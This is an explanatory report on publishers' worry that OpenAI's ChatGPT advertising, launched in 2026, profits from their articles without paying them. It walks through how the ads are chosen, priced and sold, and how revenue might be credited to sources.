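# Publishers' fear that ChatGPT ads will profit OpenAI at their expense

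## What publishers feared in January 2026

OpenAI launched its chatbot, ChatGPT, in 2022 and ran no ads in it for more than three years. On 16 January 2026, the company announced that it would soon test them. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, wrote that the test would include only logged-in adults in the United States who used the free version or Go, an $8-a-month subscription. Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers would see no ads. Labelled ads would appear at the bottom of answers when a sponsored product was relevant to the conversation, but not near topics such as health or politics. Simo listed five principles for advertising, including that ads would not influence answers and that OpenAI would never sell users' data to advertisers. She did not mention publishers of news, magazines or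 specialist content.

On 29 January, Digiday's *Media Briefing*, a weekly newsletter for people who work in media, covered the publishers' side. It took its headline from an executive who called the plan for ChatGPT ads "a bitter pill". Publishers feared that OpenAI would build an advertising business on articles it had not paid for, while keeping readers away from their sites and competing for their advertisers.

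### How a publisher's web page earns money

Most of a publisher's online revenue depends on people visiting its site. Advertisers pay to show display ads on article pages, often at a CPM, the price of showing an ad a thousand times. At a CPM of $10, for example, a page with three ads earns three cents per visit, so a site that relies on display ads needs many visits. Some readers come back often enough to subscribe. Others click on a link in a product review and buy the product, and the shop pays the publisher a commission, called affiliate revenue.

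The Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2026* (2026) surveyed 280 editors, chief executives and digital leaders in 51 countries and territories. Subscription and membership were a revenue priority for 76% of them, display ads for 68%, native ads, which imitate the look of a publisher's own articles, for 64%, and events for 54%. Payments from technology platforms for content were a priority for 37%, and interest in them had almost doubled in two years. Subscriptions, memberships and both kinds of ads depend on people visiting the publisher's site.

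Affiliate commissions are the clearest example of publishers' dependence on search traffic. A reader who learns from an AI-written summary in Google's results which vacuum cleaner to buy never reaches the link that would have earned the publisher a commission. Penske Media, the publisher of *Rolling Stone* and *The Hollywood Reporter*, has sued Google over these summaries, called AI Overviews. According to Search Engine Land, Penske blames them for a one-third drop in its affiliate revenue by late 2024. The figure is Penske's own, and Google calls the claims meritless.

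### The older bargain with search engines

Many visits come from search. A search engine indexes web pages using a program called a crawler. When someone searches, the engine shows a headline, a line or two of text and a link. Publishers let the crawler in and get readers in return. The UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), described this exchange in its *Consultation* (2026) on 28 January, the day before the Digiday briefing. Using data from 13 responses to its requests for information, the CMA found that Google supplied 37% of news and press publishers' online referrals (visits that begin with a click on another service), more than all other outside sources combined.

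This bargain was an informal custom that lasted because it suited both sides. Penske called it a "fundamental fair exchange" in a February 2026 court filing, while Google, as Search Engine Journal reported, answers that it never "promised to deliver" any traffic. Both descriptions may be accurate. Even the short extracts under the headlines helped publishers, because they gave people a reason to click. The CMA cites research that Google published in 2019, in which showing less of publishers' content in search results cut the traffic to their sites by 45%.

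A complete answer can substitute for the article it draws on, because a satisfied user has no need to open the source. Publishers were already worried about this before OpenAI said anything about ads. The Reuters Institute reported that Google search traffic to more than 2,500 news sites fell by a third between November 2024 and November 2025, though it could not say how much of the fall came from AI Overviews. Respondents to its survey expected to lose another 43% of their search traffic over three years, and around a fifth expected to lose more than three-quarters.

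### How articles get into ChatGPT

Publishers' work enters ChatGPT's answers at two points. The first is training, when OpenAI builds a model from large amounts of text, which may include publishers' articles. The model keeps no record of which articles its general knowledge came from, so an answer based on training alone does not normally lead the reader back to a source.

Retrieval happens later, while the user waits for an answer. ChatGPT fetches web pages relevant to the question and uses them to write its answer, naming and linking the sources in or beside the text. Court papers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It allows a model whose training ended months ago to report last night's election result using an article published this morning. The advocacy group Public Knowledge argues in *Is There a Middle Ground in the Tug of War* that AI developers need journalism for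 both training and retrieval, and that they depend on timely sources to keep answers current.

Publishers have some control over whether OpenAI uses their pages for training or search. A site's robots.txt file specifies which pages crawlers may visit, and OpenAI runs a separate crawler for each purpose. GPTBot gathers text that may be used for training, while OAI-SearchBot finds pages for ChatGPT's search answers. A publisher can block either one and allow the other. But a third program, ChatGPT-User, visits pages in response to users' questions, and OpenAI warns that robots.txt rules may not apply to those visits. Blocking GPTBot also doesn't remove anything from a model already trained on the site.

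Under a licensing deal, an AI company pays a publisher, usually a fixed fee, to use or display its content. The deal gives OpenAI permission, and sometimes access, that it would otherwise lack or have to argue for. *OpenAI not planning to share advertising revenue with publishers* (Tobitt, 2026) lists The Washington Post, News Corp, The Guardian, the Financial Times and Condé Nast as OpenAI partners, and The New York Times and Ziff Davis as publishers suing it. Most publishers are in neither group. The Open Markets Institute's *Landmark New Report Warns That A Flawed AI Content Market is Accelerating* describes a market with a few large deals at the top, new licensing marketplaces below them, and a majority of publishers and creators who receive no payment. The publishers in this dispute therefore include both companies that OpenAI already pays and companies that have never had an offer.

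### Who said what in the briefing

An anonymous publishing executive told Digiday that OpenAI was already "cutting into our business model" and earning money from ChatGPT through subscriptions. Ads made this worse because they tied the money more closely to publishers' articles. The articles fill out an answer, and an advertiser pays to appear beside it because the reader may buy something there. "You're getting all of this for free from us," the executive said. Asked for comment, an OpenAI spokesperson said only that the company was focused on its American test. Digiday added that publishers with licensing deals might ask for a share of the ad revenue when those deals came up for renewal. In June, OpenAI confirmed that it had no plans to share that revenue.

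The same executive expected ads to keep people inside the chat. Someone planning a trip would get a thorough answer with a booking link right next to it, and would have even less reason to click on the small link to a source. One mock-up in OpenAI's announcement shows a similar case, with a sponsored listing for desert cottages in a conversation about visiting Santa Fe, where a travel magazine would have hoped to earn something from the reader.

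The prediction is plausible, but it doesn't separate the effect of the answer from the effect of the ad below it. *OpenAI's 2026* (Arnould, 2026) reports that Varun Shetty, OpenAI's vice president of media partnerships, told publishers the day before the announcement that people who see an answer are "naturally" less likely to click through than people who see only a link. He was speaking of answers with no ads. If the answer causes most of the loss in visits, the ad may add little. Shetty also reminded publishers that they could keep out of ChatGPT search by editing robots.txt. That is a fair reply to the charge that OpenAI takes what it wants for search, though a publisher that leaves also gives up any visits the citations bring.

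Marcel Semmler of Bauer Media, a magazine and radio group, was calmer, saying his team was watching developments but was not at "panic level". He worried less about the ads than about "distribution power and dependency". Once a company earns money from its answers, he argued, the business will shape which content appears in them, how they refer to sources and who captures the value. OpenAI's promise that ads do not influence answers rules out advertisers buying better mentions, but it doesn't cover how OpenAI chooses among publishers that have reported the same story. Semmler saw opportunity as well as risk, and wanted publishers to have "a seat at the table" as partners with clear rules.

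The speakers disagreed about advertisers' budgets. Scott Messer, who runs the publisher consultancy Messer Media, thought ChatGPT would not seriously erode spending on display ads across the open web for a few years. Advertisers were spending experimental money, perhaps $1 million each, and he put the whole advertising market at $400 billion. It would take 4,000 such advertisers to shift one per cent of that total. The anonymous executive was more worried, because budgets are finite and an audience as engaged as ChatGPT's is tempting to advertisers. OpenAI was then claiming 800 million weekly users.

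David Caswell, founder of the consultancy StoryFlow, expected ChatGPT to take money from search ads much more than from display ads sold by CPM, because people who describe in detail what they want to buy give a far stronger signal of intent. He compared it to having a personal *Consumer Reports* for every product. His prediction ought to reassure newspapers that sell display ads and worry Google. It is less comforting for publishers of product reviews, because in his comparison ChatGPT does their job, and their commissions come from readers who are about to buy.

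Caroline Giegerich, vice president of AI at the IAB, the trade body for digital media and marketing, said publishers already have working ad systems, long relationships with advertisers and robust measurement. She doubted that these strengths would be enough, and expected publishers to watch awareness budgets closely, the money brands spend on becoming known rather than on immediate sales. Publishers' measurements suit awareness campaigns, but if OpenAI could show that a ChatGPT ad led to a purchase, advertisers would judge ChatGPT by a standard that few publishers can meet.

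Messer worried more about Google, which had gained "an incentive to keep the traffic to themselves" by putting ads into AI Overviews. Messer feared that more ads there would crowd out ordinary search results entirely. Publishers did depend far more on Google for traffic. Google search alone sent news sites 500 times as many referrals as ChatGPT did, by the Reuters Institute's count, so OpenAI had few visits to take away. A publisher can also block OpenAI's search crawler and lose little, but the CMA judged that publishers have no realistic option but to allow Google's.

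### What kind of evidence this is

The briefing relies on five people, only two of whom worked for publishers. The charge of free use, the prediction about visits and the most urgent version of the worry about budgets all came from the anonymous executive alone. Digiday does not say whether that executive's company had a licensing deal with OpenAI, which would mean its work was not being used for free. All five people were also forecasting, because OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) dates the first ads to 9 February, eleven days after the briefing. None of them could have seen how often people clicked on the ads or which budgets the money came from. Digiday's own staff did not agree that the business would work. Another January article, Digiday's *Bold Call*, suggested that OpenAI's move into ads might have come too late, in which case there would be little revenue to dispute.

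The Reuters Institute survey gives a broader view of the mood, though its researchers chose the respondents rather than sampling at random. It suggests that Semmler was closer to the typical executive than the anonymous speaker was. Among respondents, 53% felt confident about their own company's prospects, while 38% felt confident about journalism in general. Asked about income from AI companies, from licences or a share of chatbot ad revenue, 20% expected a substantial sum, 49% a minor one and 20% nothing.

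"A bitter pill" is also a charge of unfairness, and competition alone does not make it good. A new rival can take readers and advertisers from a newspaper without wronging it. The charge needs something more, namely that the newspaper's own articles help to earn the rival's money and that the newspaper sees none of it. Put as claims that evidence could confirm or refute, the complaint comes to this:

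1. Publishers' content supports the ads. This holds if ChatGPT shows ads beside answers that draw on publishers' articles, and if OpenAI would earn less from those ads without the articles.
2. Readers stop visiting publishers' sites, and publishers lose control over how their work reaches people. To count against the ads in particular, the loss has to be greater than AI answers would cause without them.
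3. Advertisers move money to ChatGPT that they would otherwise have spent with publishers, as opposed to money from search budgets or from funds set aside for experiments.
4. Publishers get no cut. In January OpenAI had announced none, but some publishers had licensing deals, and a fixed fee is a payment even if it does not rise with ad sales.

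## How ads in ChatGPT are chosen, priced and sold

OpenAI sells the space below ChatGPT's answers, and its own software decides which ad goes there. The company published a description of that software on 21 October 2026. Its *Engineering* page lists the description as "How we built ChatGPT's novel ad stack for user trust and relevance". An ad stack is the set of programs that find, price and display ads. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) summarizes the steps, and OpenAI's help pages for advertisers give details of the signals and prices.

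### One ad, from question to purchase

Suppose a man in Ohio who uses the free version asks ChatGPT what to pack for a week's walking in Scotland. ChatGPT writes an answer, perhaps using a kit list from a walking magazine's website. Meanwhile, separate services with their own models and code look for an ad. If they are slow or fail, he still gets his answer on time.

OpenAI doesn't show ads to subscribers on its ad-free plans, or to anyone who says they are under 18 or whose age its software predicts to be under 18. Free users can also turn ads off if they accept fewer free messages a day.

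The conversation also has to qualify. According to Digiday's *As OpenAI's ChatGPT ad delivery improves*, the system first screens out sensitive conversations, then checks relevance, then runs an auction. OpenAI lists health, mental health and politics as off limits, and *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) adds emotionally vulnerable contexts. A request for a packing list easily qualifies, but a question about whether to walk on an injured knee probably doesn't.

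To find a match, the system turns the conversation into search queries and into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. It then looks for ads whose embeddings are close to the conversation's. A language model that OpenAI has trained further for this job proposes candidate ads. According to *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026), the model interprets what the user wants over several turns of a conversation. If the man mentioned two messages ago that he already owns good boots, the model can in principle take that into account.

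OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, an introduction for advertisers, lists the signals used to choose ads, including the context and intent of the current conversation, the ad's headline and text, and the page it links to. Advertisers can add context hints, which describe conversations, topics or keywords where their product may be relevant, but a hint doesn't guarantee that the ad will appear in any particular conversation. If the user has left personalization on, the system also uses their wider ChatGPT activity, which OpenAI described in February as past chats and past interactions with ads. The list doesn't include the web pages that ChatGPT fetched for its answer. The magazine's kit list could still affect the choice indirectly if the ad system uses the answer as part of the conversation.

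The candidate ads then go through checks on eligibility, relevance and engagement. Other filters apply each advertiser's targeting, enforce OpenAI's policies, keep campaigns within budget and remove duplicates. An auction, not the language model, determines which ad wins and what it costs.

OpenAI calls its ad auction a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. Its help page doesn't give the formula, but auctions of this type usually multiply each bid by a relevance score. Say a shoe shop bids $5 a click and scores 0.5 for relevance, while a rain jacket maker bids $4 and scores 0.9. The weighted bids are 2.5 and 3.6, so the jacket maker wins despite bidding less. It pays only enough to stay ahead of the shoe shop, which is 2.5 divided by 0.9, or about $2.78 a click. The bid is therefore the most an advertiser can be charged for a click, and the actual price is often lower.

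Even after the auction, the system can withhold an ad that looks inappropriate or arrives too late. Otherwise, the jacket ad appears below the answer under a sponsored label, with the maker's name and logo, a headline, a description, an image and a link. One model answers the man, and another writes a neutral introduction to the ad.

The jacket maker can pay for every thousand times the ad is shown (CPM) or for each click (CPC). It can also ask the system to look for people who are likely to buy, though if it is billed by click, it still pays for clicks and not for sales. If the man buys the jacket, code on the maker's website, called a pixel, can report the sale to OpenAI. The maker learns how many people saw the ad, clicked and bought, but doesn't see the conversation. The jacket maker pays OpenAI, and the walking magazine has no part in the transaction, even if its kit list made the answer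 worth reading.

Advertisers can also buy through agencies and technology firms, which help with budgets, bids and ads. But OpenAI's own system makes every delivery decision, according to the company's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*. In the interview *OpenAI is Opening the Window on Its Ad Ambitions*, an OpenAI executive said this is because people use ChatGPT differently from other platforms and the company wants the ads to fit into their conversations.

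In August, MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) reported that some ads had little to do with the conversation above them. The same month, Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa published the first academic audit of the ads, using 91 simulated accounts. They found that lower-income users were more likely to see ads and that most of the ads were for consumer goods, according to Communicate's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. OpenAI doesn't include income among the signals it lists for choosing ads, but a person's chats can reveal a good deal about it.

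### What the principles promise, and to whom

OpenAI set out five principles for advertising in January, before it had shown a single ad:

- Mission alignment: advertising supports the company's mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and makes AI more accessible.
- Answer independence: ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, which OpenAI optimizes for what is most helpful to the user. Ads are always separate and clearly labelled.
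- Conversation privacy: OpenAI keeps conversations private from advertisers and never sells them users' data.
- Choice and control: users can turn off personalization and clear their ad data, and OpenAI will always offer a way to avoid ads, including a paid tier.
- Long-term value: OpenAI does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT, and it puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

Microsoft and Google also sell ads in their AI products, according to a comparison from May in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), while Anthropic has committed to keeping its assistant, Claude, free of them.

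Of OpenAI's five promises, answer independence matters most to someone who relies on the answer. The walker can expect that no jacket maker has paid for a recommendation in ChatGPT's packing advice. The design that OpenAI described in October supports this, since the ad system can fail completely without affecting the answer. But OpenAI could still train the answering model to favour some products, and users would have no way to find out. NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* credits the writer Alberto Romano with the point that nobody outside can audit the answers without access to the training data or the fine-tuning. This is not evidence that OpenAI has broken its promise.

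OpenAI's promise covers the answers ChatGPT gives, and it is hard to see how it could extend to an agent whose sponsor wants to sell something. In OpenAI's January mock-up, the traveller to Santa Fe could put questions directly to the cottage company. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted on his blog that day that the advertiser can presumably influence the answers in such a chat as much as it likes. OpenAI was testing such chats by July, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI is running a mature advertising operation just 6 months after launch*. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced tests of Sponsored Agents, in which people who click an ad can start a conversation with an agent that the business sponsors.

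The five principles make commitments to users but none to publishers, and their provisions on advertisers are mainly restrictions. Publishers get no assurance that ChatGPT will cite them, no say over which ads appear below answers that draw on their reporting, and no share of the proceeds. The principle of long-term value is the most relevant to publishers' fears. The anonymous executive in Digiday's January briefing expected ads to keep people inside the chat, and OpenAI says it doesn't optimize for the time people spend there. But someone can get a satisfactory answer, leave ChatGPT quickly and still never visit the site the answer came from.

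### Selling the space

OpenAI first told marketers that the ads would start on 6 February, then moved the date to 9 February without explanation. It was also careful about its message, according to Digiday's *'Being very careful'*. It sent the test advertisers nearly two pages of dos and don'ts and asked to review any of their public statements that mentioned OpenAI or the revenue opportunity.

OpenAI asked advertisers to commit at least $250,000, and one ad buyer said the figure had since risen to as much as $1 million a month. The price per thousand times an ad appeared (CPM) was around $60, or six cents each time. David Dweck, president of the agency Go Fish, complained that OpenAI had priced the ads "as aggressively as live sports". Phillip Thune, chief executive of the search advertising firm Adthena, said OpenAI had approached a growing number of his roughly 400 clients and that most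 of them had declined. Companies that took part included Ford, Adobe, Target, HelloFresh and the grocery chain Albertsons.

Many advertisers who signed up then found that OpenAI couldn't spend their money. One advertising executive told Digiday that a campaign had used only $2,500 of its $250,000 budget in four weeks. At a $60 CPM, that buys about 42,000 showings, while the full budget would buy more than four million. Digiday adds that the campaign brought in "200 clients", which looks like a mistake for "clicks". If so, each click cost $12.50. A senior executive at a large agency said OpenAI could spend only about $100 per client per week until the middle of April.

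The shortage had at least two causes. OpenAI had limited the pilot to a small part of its audience, less than 10% of eligible users according to one participant, and it applied strict standards at each stage of screening. This caution made sense for a company that depends on its users' trust, but it made it hard for advertisers to spend the minimum they had committed. An executive at a media network said that when advertisers asked for their unspent money back, OpenAI saw no reason to return it. The executive had to move clients in and out of the pilot to free up the funds. Netflix, by contrast, had offered refunds when its ads fell short of their guaranteed audience.

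Supply had improved by about the end of May, when four of the seven executives who spoke to Digiday said they were seeing more ads and spending more. The size of the improvement is unclear because Digiday's original report described the fill rate, the share of available slots that contain an ad, as climbing "as much as 30% to 50% to what they were at the launch". Digiday's *ChatGPT ad delivery struggles are testing advertiser patience* infers that at least half the slots were still empty. That follows if the fill rate had reached 30% to 50%, but not if it had risen by that much from an unknown starting point. OpenAI had unused ad space in the autumn, when it signed deals with the ad technology firms Magnite and PubMatic to fill it, as The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reported.

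OpenAI made the ads easier to buy while it worked on supply. It cut the minimum commitment to $50,000, then dropped it in May when it opened Ads Manager, a self-service tool for American advertisers. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) notes that this mattered most to smaller businesses, which can't afford to hand all their ad buying to an agency. OpenAI also introduced bidding by the click, and now recommends starting with a maximum bid of $3 to $5. By the end of August, most campaigns were either priced by the click or optimized for an outcome such as a sale.

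In October, The Information's *OpenAI Accelerates Ad Sprint With Meta Hires, Slashed Prices* reported that OpenAI had also cut its ad prices. According to Shopifreaks, OpenAI had begun offering promotional credits to new advertisers in July, so some of them were paying less than the going rate.

In the earlier example, a publisher earned three cents from a visit to a page with three ads. OpenAI earned six cents from showing a single ChatGPT ad at the launch price, and would still earn three cents at half that price. ChatGPT can also show another ad with each follow-up question, which several of Digiday's executives had seen it do.

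OpenAI expanded faster abroad. In late March, it announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand. By 11 August it had launched the ads in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, and by the end of that month it was selling them in more than 40 countries. EconoTimes put the number of countries at 89 in October. A September deal also opened ChatGPT to Amazon's advertisers (Hale, 2026, *More ads are coming to ChatGPT as Amazon signs new OpenAI deal*).

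For the first five months, almost every ad showed one product from one advertiser, with a headline, a short description, an image and a link. In August, Modern Retail (2026) described the first big change, a carousel that shows several products side by side. OpenAI takes the details from retailers' product feeds, and its system selects the products and determines whether to show a carousel. The carousel somewhat resembles the "best rain jackets" roundups from which some publishers earn commissions, but retailers pay to appear in it.

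In October, OpenAI announced that it would test visual ads in the United States, at first while ChatGPT is generating an image. The ads show a product, someone using it or the experience it makes possible, and they stay separate from the image the user asked for. On 26 October the company also opened a multi-image format to advertisers as a beta, according to OpenAI's *Creating ads for ChatGPT Ads*. Publishers have a weaker claim to the visual ad business, because someone waiting for a picture isn't reading an answer based on a publisher's article.

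### What the ads earn

OpenAI announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (31 August 2026) that ChatGPT ads had reached an annualized revenue run rate of $1 billion less than 200 days after their launch. Tens of thousands of advertisers were using them, and small and medium-sized businesses made up what the company called a material share.

A run rate takes the revenue of a recent period and scales it up to a year. If OpenAI earned about $83 million from ads in August, for example, its run rate was $1 billion. Its actual ad revenue to date was much smaller, because it had been selling ads for less than a year and had started from nothing. The Next Web (2026) put the run rate at $100 million around the beginning of April. If revenue then grew by the same percentage every month until it reached the August pace, OpenAI earned roughly $165 million from April through August. If the pace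 rose in a straight line, it earned about $230 million. Sales in February and March would add little to either figure.

The April run rate is hard to reconcile with advertisers' accounts. $100 million a year is about $1.9 million a week. At $100 per client per week, the amount one agency executive remembered from the period, OpenAI would have needed some 19,000 advertisers, but it was then working with only a small group. That agency's clients may have been unusually badly served. The run rate may also have counted money that advertisers had committed but OpenAI had not yet earned.

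$1 billion a year spread over more than a billion weekly users is about $1 per user, or two cents a week. At a $60 CPM, showing each user 17 ads a year would bring in that dollar. At $3 a click, one click per user every three years would be enough. The billion includes subscribers who never see ads, teenagers whom OpenAI excludes and people in countries where the ads had not yet started, so those who do see ads must bring in more than $1 each on average, but still not much.

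Axios reports that OpenAI aims for $2.5 billion in ad revenue in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030. The 2026 goal looks out of reach based on the company's own numbers. To earn the rest of that $2.5 billion between September and December, OpenAI would need an average run rate of nearly $7 billion, about seven times the August level. EconoTimes was still quoting the August figure on 22 October.

The 2030 goal of $100 billion a year is harder to judge. At the 1.2 billion weekly users that OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) reported in October, that would be about $83 per user a year. AdExchanger's *At its first ever Cannes* notes that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, took 17 years to pass $100 billion in annual ad revenue. OpenAI's ad business has grown very quickly so far, but it started from almost nothing, so that growth is little help in predicting where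 revenue will level off.

Chat may not stay at the centre of the product. In July, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, a version of a "super app" that combines AI agents and coding tools and gives ordinary chat a smaller role. Battelle (2026), in *Again, What About the AI Ads?*, asked how the company could reach $100 billion from ads in chat while folding chat into a paid product for office workers. He noted that ChatGPT was still only a chat app on phones and suggested that its advertising business might end up there.

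## Does publishers' content pay for the ads?

Publishers feared that "they'll be underwriting OpenAI's ad business", as Digiday put it in January. They don't send OpenAI money, but they do pay the reporters and product testers whose work may end up in ChatGPT's answers. A publisher underwrites the ads to the extent that its content adds more to OpenAI's ad earnings than OpenAI pays the publisher in licensing fees.

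### Three meanings of underwriting

Publishers' articles may have helped train the model. To find out what that is worth, OpenAI would have to train a second model without the articles, run ads beside both models' answers and compare the revenue. Nobody outside the company could do this. The comparison would also give only one figure for all publishers together, with no record of how to divide it among them.

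Retrieval links publishers' content to ad revenue more directly, because ChatGPT fetches a publisher's page for the same answer that has an ad below it. The anonymous executive in Digiday's briefing seems to have had this link in mind. Testing it would require a log of the pages ChatGPT fetched for each answer, the ad below it and what the ad earned. OpenAI would also need to withhold publishers' pages from some answers at random, to see whether the ads then earned less.

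Publishers' content may also attract the people whom advertisers pay to reach. Someone who checks the news on ChatGPT in the morning may come back in the afternoon to ask about running shoes, and only the second answer has an ad. Newspapers have long worked this way, attracting readers with war reporting and advertisers with a travel section. Showing that ChatGPT works this way too would require evidence that people would use it less if it stopped using publishers' work in its answers.

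The little evidence on what draws people to ChatGPT suggests that most come for something other than publishers' content. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) describes the share of the public that gets news from chatbots as small but growing. Tech Digest reports that 24% of ChatGPT conversations in July 2025 sought information of any kind, up from 14% a year earlier. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) cites usage research in which requests for product and service recommendations made up about 2% of conversations.

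### The argument, tested on three questions

The retrieval version of the complaint is the easiest to test. It has four premises:

1. ChatGPT's answers draw on publishers' work.
2. OpenAI sells ads beside those answers.
3. The work adds to what the ads earn.
4. OpenAI doesn't pay the publishers for that addition.

Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the publisher. Most have no licensing deal, and even those that do may be paid more or less than their work adds. Whether the other three premises hold depends largely on what the user asks.

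In September 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues put 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT three times each. It displayed at least one source in 78.6% of its responses, and editorial and review sites made up 56.7% of the domains it displayed. The second figure is rough because a language model sorted the domains into types and the researchers checked only a sample. TechRadar appeared in 13.8% of the responses that had sources, and Tom's Guide in 12%. A displayed source doesn't prove that the answer relied on it, but ChatGPT can't test a phone's camera itself, so any comparison of cameras has to start with somebody who has used them, whether a reviewer, the manufacturer or a Reddit user. Readers may not notice that the comparison began with someone else, because ChatGPT worded 79% of its product recommendations as a personal preference, such as "my pick".

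Ads are common on shopping questions, though estimates vary widely. *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* (Deda, 2026) reports that the search marketing company SE Ranking found ads on 25.94% of 50,006 commercial prompts in July. In the same month, OtterlyAI found them on 76.4% of answers to shopping questions. A little earlier, *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses* (Robinson, 2026) put the rate at about 13% across 12 categories, from 6.7% for games to 17.8% for home and garden. All three figures come from companies that sell marketing tools, and each company chose its own prompts. According to Communicate, the academic audit from August collected 3,602 ads from more than 127,000 conversations, or fewer than three per hundred.

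The third premise is plausible for the phone question, but nobody has measured it. A good answer based on reviews gives people a reason to ask ChatGPT about their next purchase. It could also reduce clicks on the ad below it if ChatGPT relies on a magazine's tests to recommend one phone and the ad offers another. SE Ranking found the advertiser's domain among the answer's sources in only 3.63% of cases, and the answer mentioned the advertiser's brand in 4.44%.

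Part of the value of good sources may never appear in the revenue from the ad below the answer. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, model an answer engine choosing between showing an ad now and keeping users happy enough to return or subscribe. In their model, the engine should show the ad only when the immediate payoff exceeds the long-term value of an ad-free answer. By the same logic, a publisher's page can earn OpenAI money through a return visit or a Plus subscription months later.

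The first premise is strongest when someone asks about very recent news, such as what happened overnight in a war, because only retrieval can supply the answer. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that GPT-5, when told to cite its sources, cited at least one web address in 97.8% of its responses to news questions. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) found that OpenAI's models tended to cite more news sources than other companies' models. Across AI systems, journalism accounts for 20–30% of citations, according to Muck Rack research quoted in the National Newspaper Association's *What is AI actually reading*.

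But OpenAI doesn't sell ads beside this answer. OpenAI's *Ad policies*, updated on 20 November 2026, exclude ads from conversations centred on disasters, crises, armed conflict, terrorism or mass-casualty incidents, as well as political campaigning and contentious social issues. A question about a football transfer or a new phone could still carry an ad.

SE Ranking did find ads on 28.76% of its news and politics prompts, but Deda explains that many of those prompts were about newspaper or newsletter subscriptions. A prompt about subscribing to the *Star-Ledger*, a New Jersey newspaper, produced an ad for a Texas electricity company. More than half the ads in the category had little to do with the prompt. So ChatGPT depends most on publishers for answers about wars and disasters, where there is no ad money to share. A publisher that specializes in such news has to base its claim on the users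 it attracts to ChatGPT, and there is little evidence that it attracts them.

The third person asks why a loop in a Python program never ends. ChatGPT can answer this from its training, or from software documentation, without fetching any publisher's page. An ad for a coding course could appear underneath, since OpenAI accepts ads for digital products and education. The second premise holds but the first fails, so the publishers have no addition to claim. They could still argue that their articles helped the model learn to write clear English, but showing how much that adds to the ad's price would be very hard.

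### How often an ad appears below a publisher's work

No published data shows how often ChatGPT's ads appear below answers that draw on publishers' content. SE Ranking could probably work out the figure, because it recorded the answer, the cited sources and any ad for each of its 50,006 prompts. But it published only how often the advertiser was also a cited source.

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) examined 7,583 Google results pages with an AI Overview and found a sponsored search ad on 164 of them (2.16%). The sample contained relatively few searches by people looking to buy something, so ads probably appear with AI Overviews more often on shopping searches.

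The separate figures for ChatGPT set rough limits on the share of answers to shopping questions that have both a source and an ad. If 78.6% of answers display a source and 25.94% carry an ad, then between 4.5% and 25.94% have both. If ads were equally likely with and without sources, the figure would be about 20%. The two rates come from different questions, and the researchers collected the first in the Netherlands and the second in the United States. The sources include shops and manufacturers as well as publishers.

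There is better evidence that ads and retrieval tend to occur on the same kinds of question. Graphite's *Do Not Force Search in Prompt Tracking* cites a Similarweb estimate that only 7% of ChatGPT responses in the United States include citations. ChatGPT searched the web 58% of the time when Graphite asked it to compare companies or products. cloro's *ChatGPT Grounding Study*, a small test with 100 prompts, found a wider gap, with ChatGPT using web sources for 86.5% of responses to commercial prompts and 0.9% of responses to informational ones. This helps the publishers' case, at least for those that publish reviews, because advertisers will pay for the small part of ChatGPT use where reviews matter.

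Citations are an imperfect measure of what ChatGPT used. A count of them would miss, for example, a review that led ChatGPT to leave a bad phone off its list. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent their questions through OpenAI's interface for software developers, the search returned about 37 pages per question and the answer cited about three. Pachal (2026), in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*, reports a similar finding by the marketing firm AirOps, that about 15% of the pages ChatGPT retrieves make it into its final answers. He argues that the rest still have value. He also cites a study in which ChatGPT relied heavily on Reddit to understand topics but rarely credited it.

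### Dividing $10 between two publishers

Suppose that publishers' pages do raise ad revenue, and that the ads below an answer earn $6 if it uses no publisher's page, $9 if it uses a page from either publisher A or publisher B, and $10 if it uses both. No single showing would earn that much. People clicked on 1.3% of the ChatGPT ads that SE Ranking bought, so at $3 a click it would take roughly 250 showings to earn $10.

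One way to pay the publishers is to give each one the revenue OpenAI would lose without its page. If A's page disappeared, B's would still be there and revenue would fall from $10 to $9, so A gets $1. B gets $1 for the same reason. But revenue would fall by $4 if both pages disappeared, so this rule pays out only half of what the two publishers add together. Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025) call this rule leave-one-out in *MaxShapley* and note that it gives too little credit to sources with overlapping information.

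The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids the problem. It adds the contributors one at a time, records how much revenue rises as each one joins, and averages the results over every possible order:

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | $3 | $1 |
| B, then A | $1 | $3 |
| Average | $2 | $2 |

Each publisher gets $2, and together they receive the full $4. Patel and colleagues list four conditions that only the Shapley value satisfies together. The shares add up to the total, contributors who add the same amount in every situation get the same share, a contributor who never adds anything gets nothing, and the shares of two separate sums can be added together.

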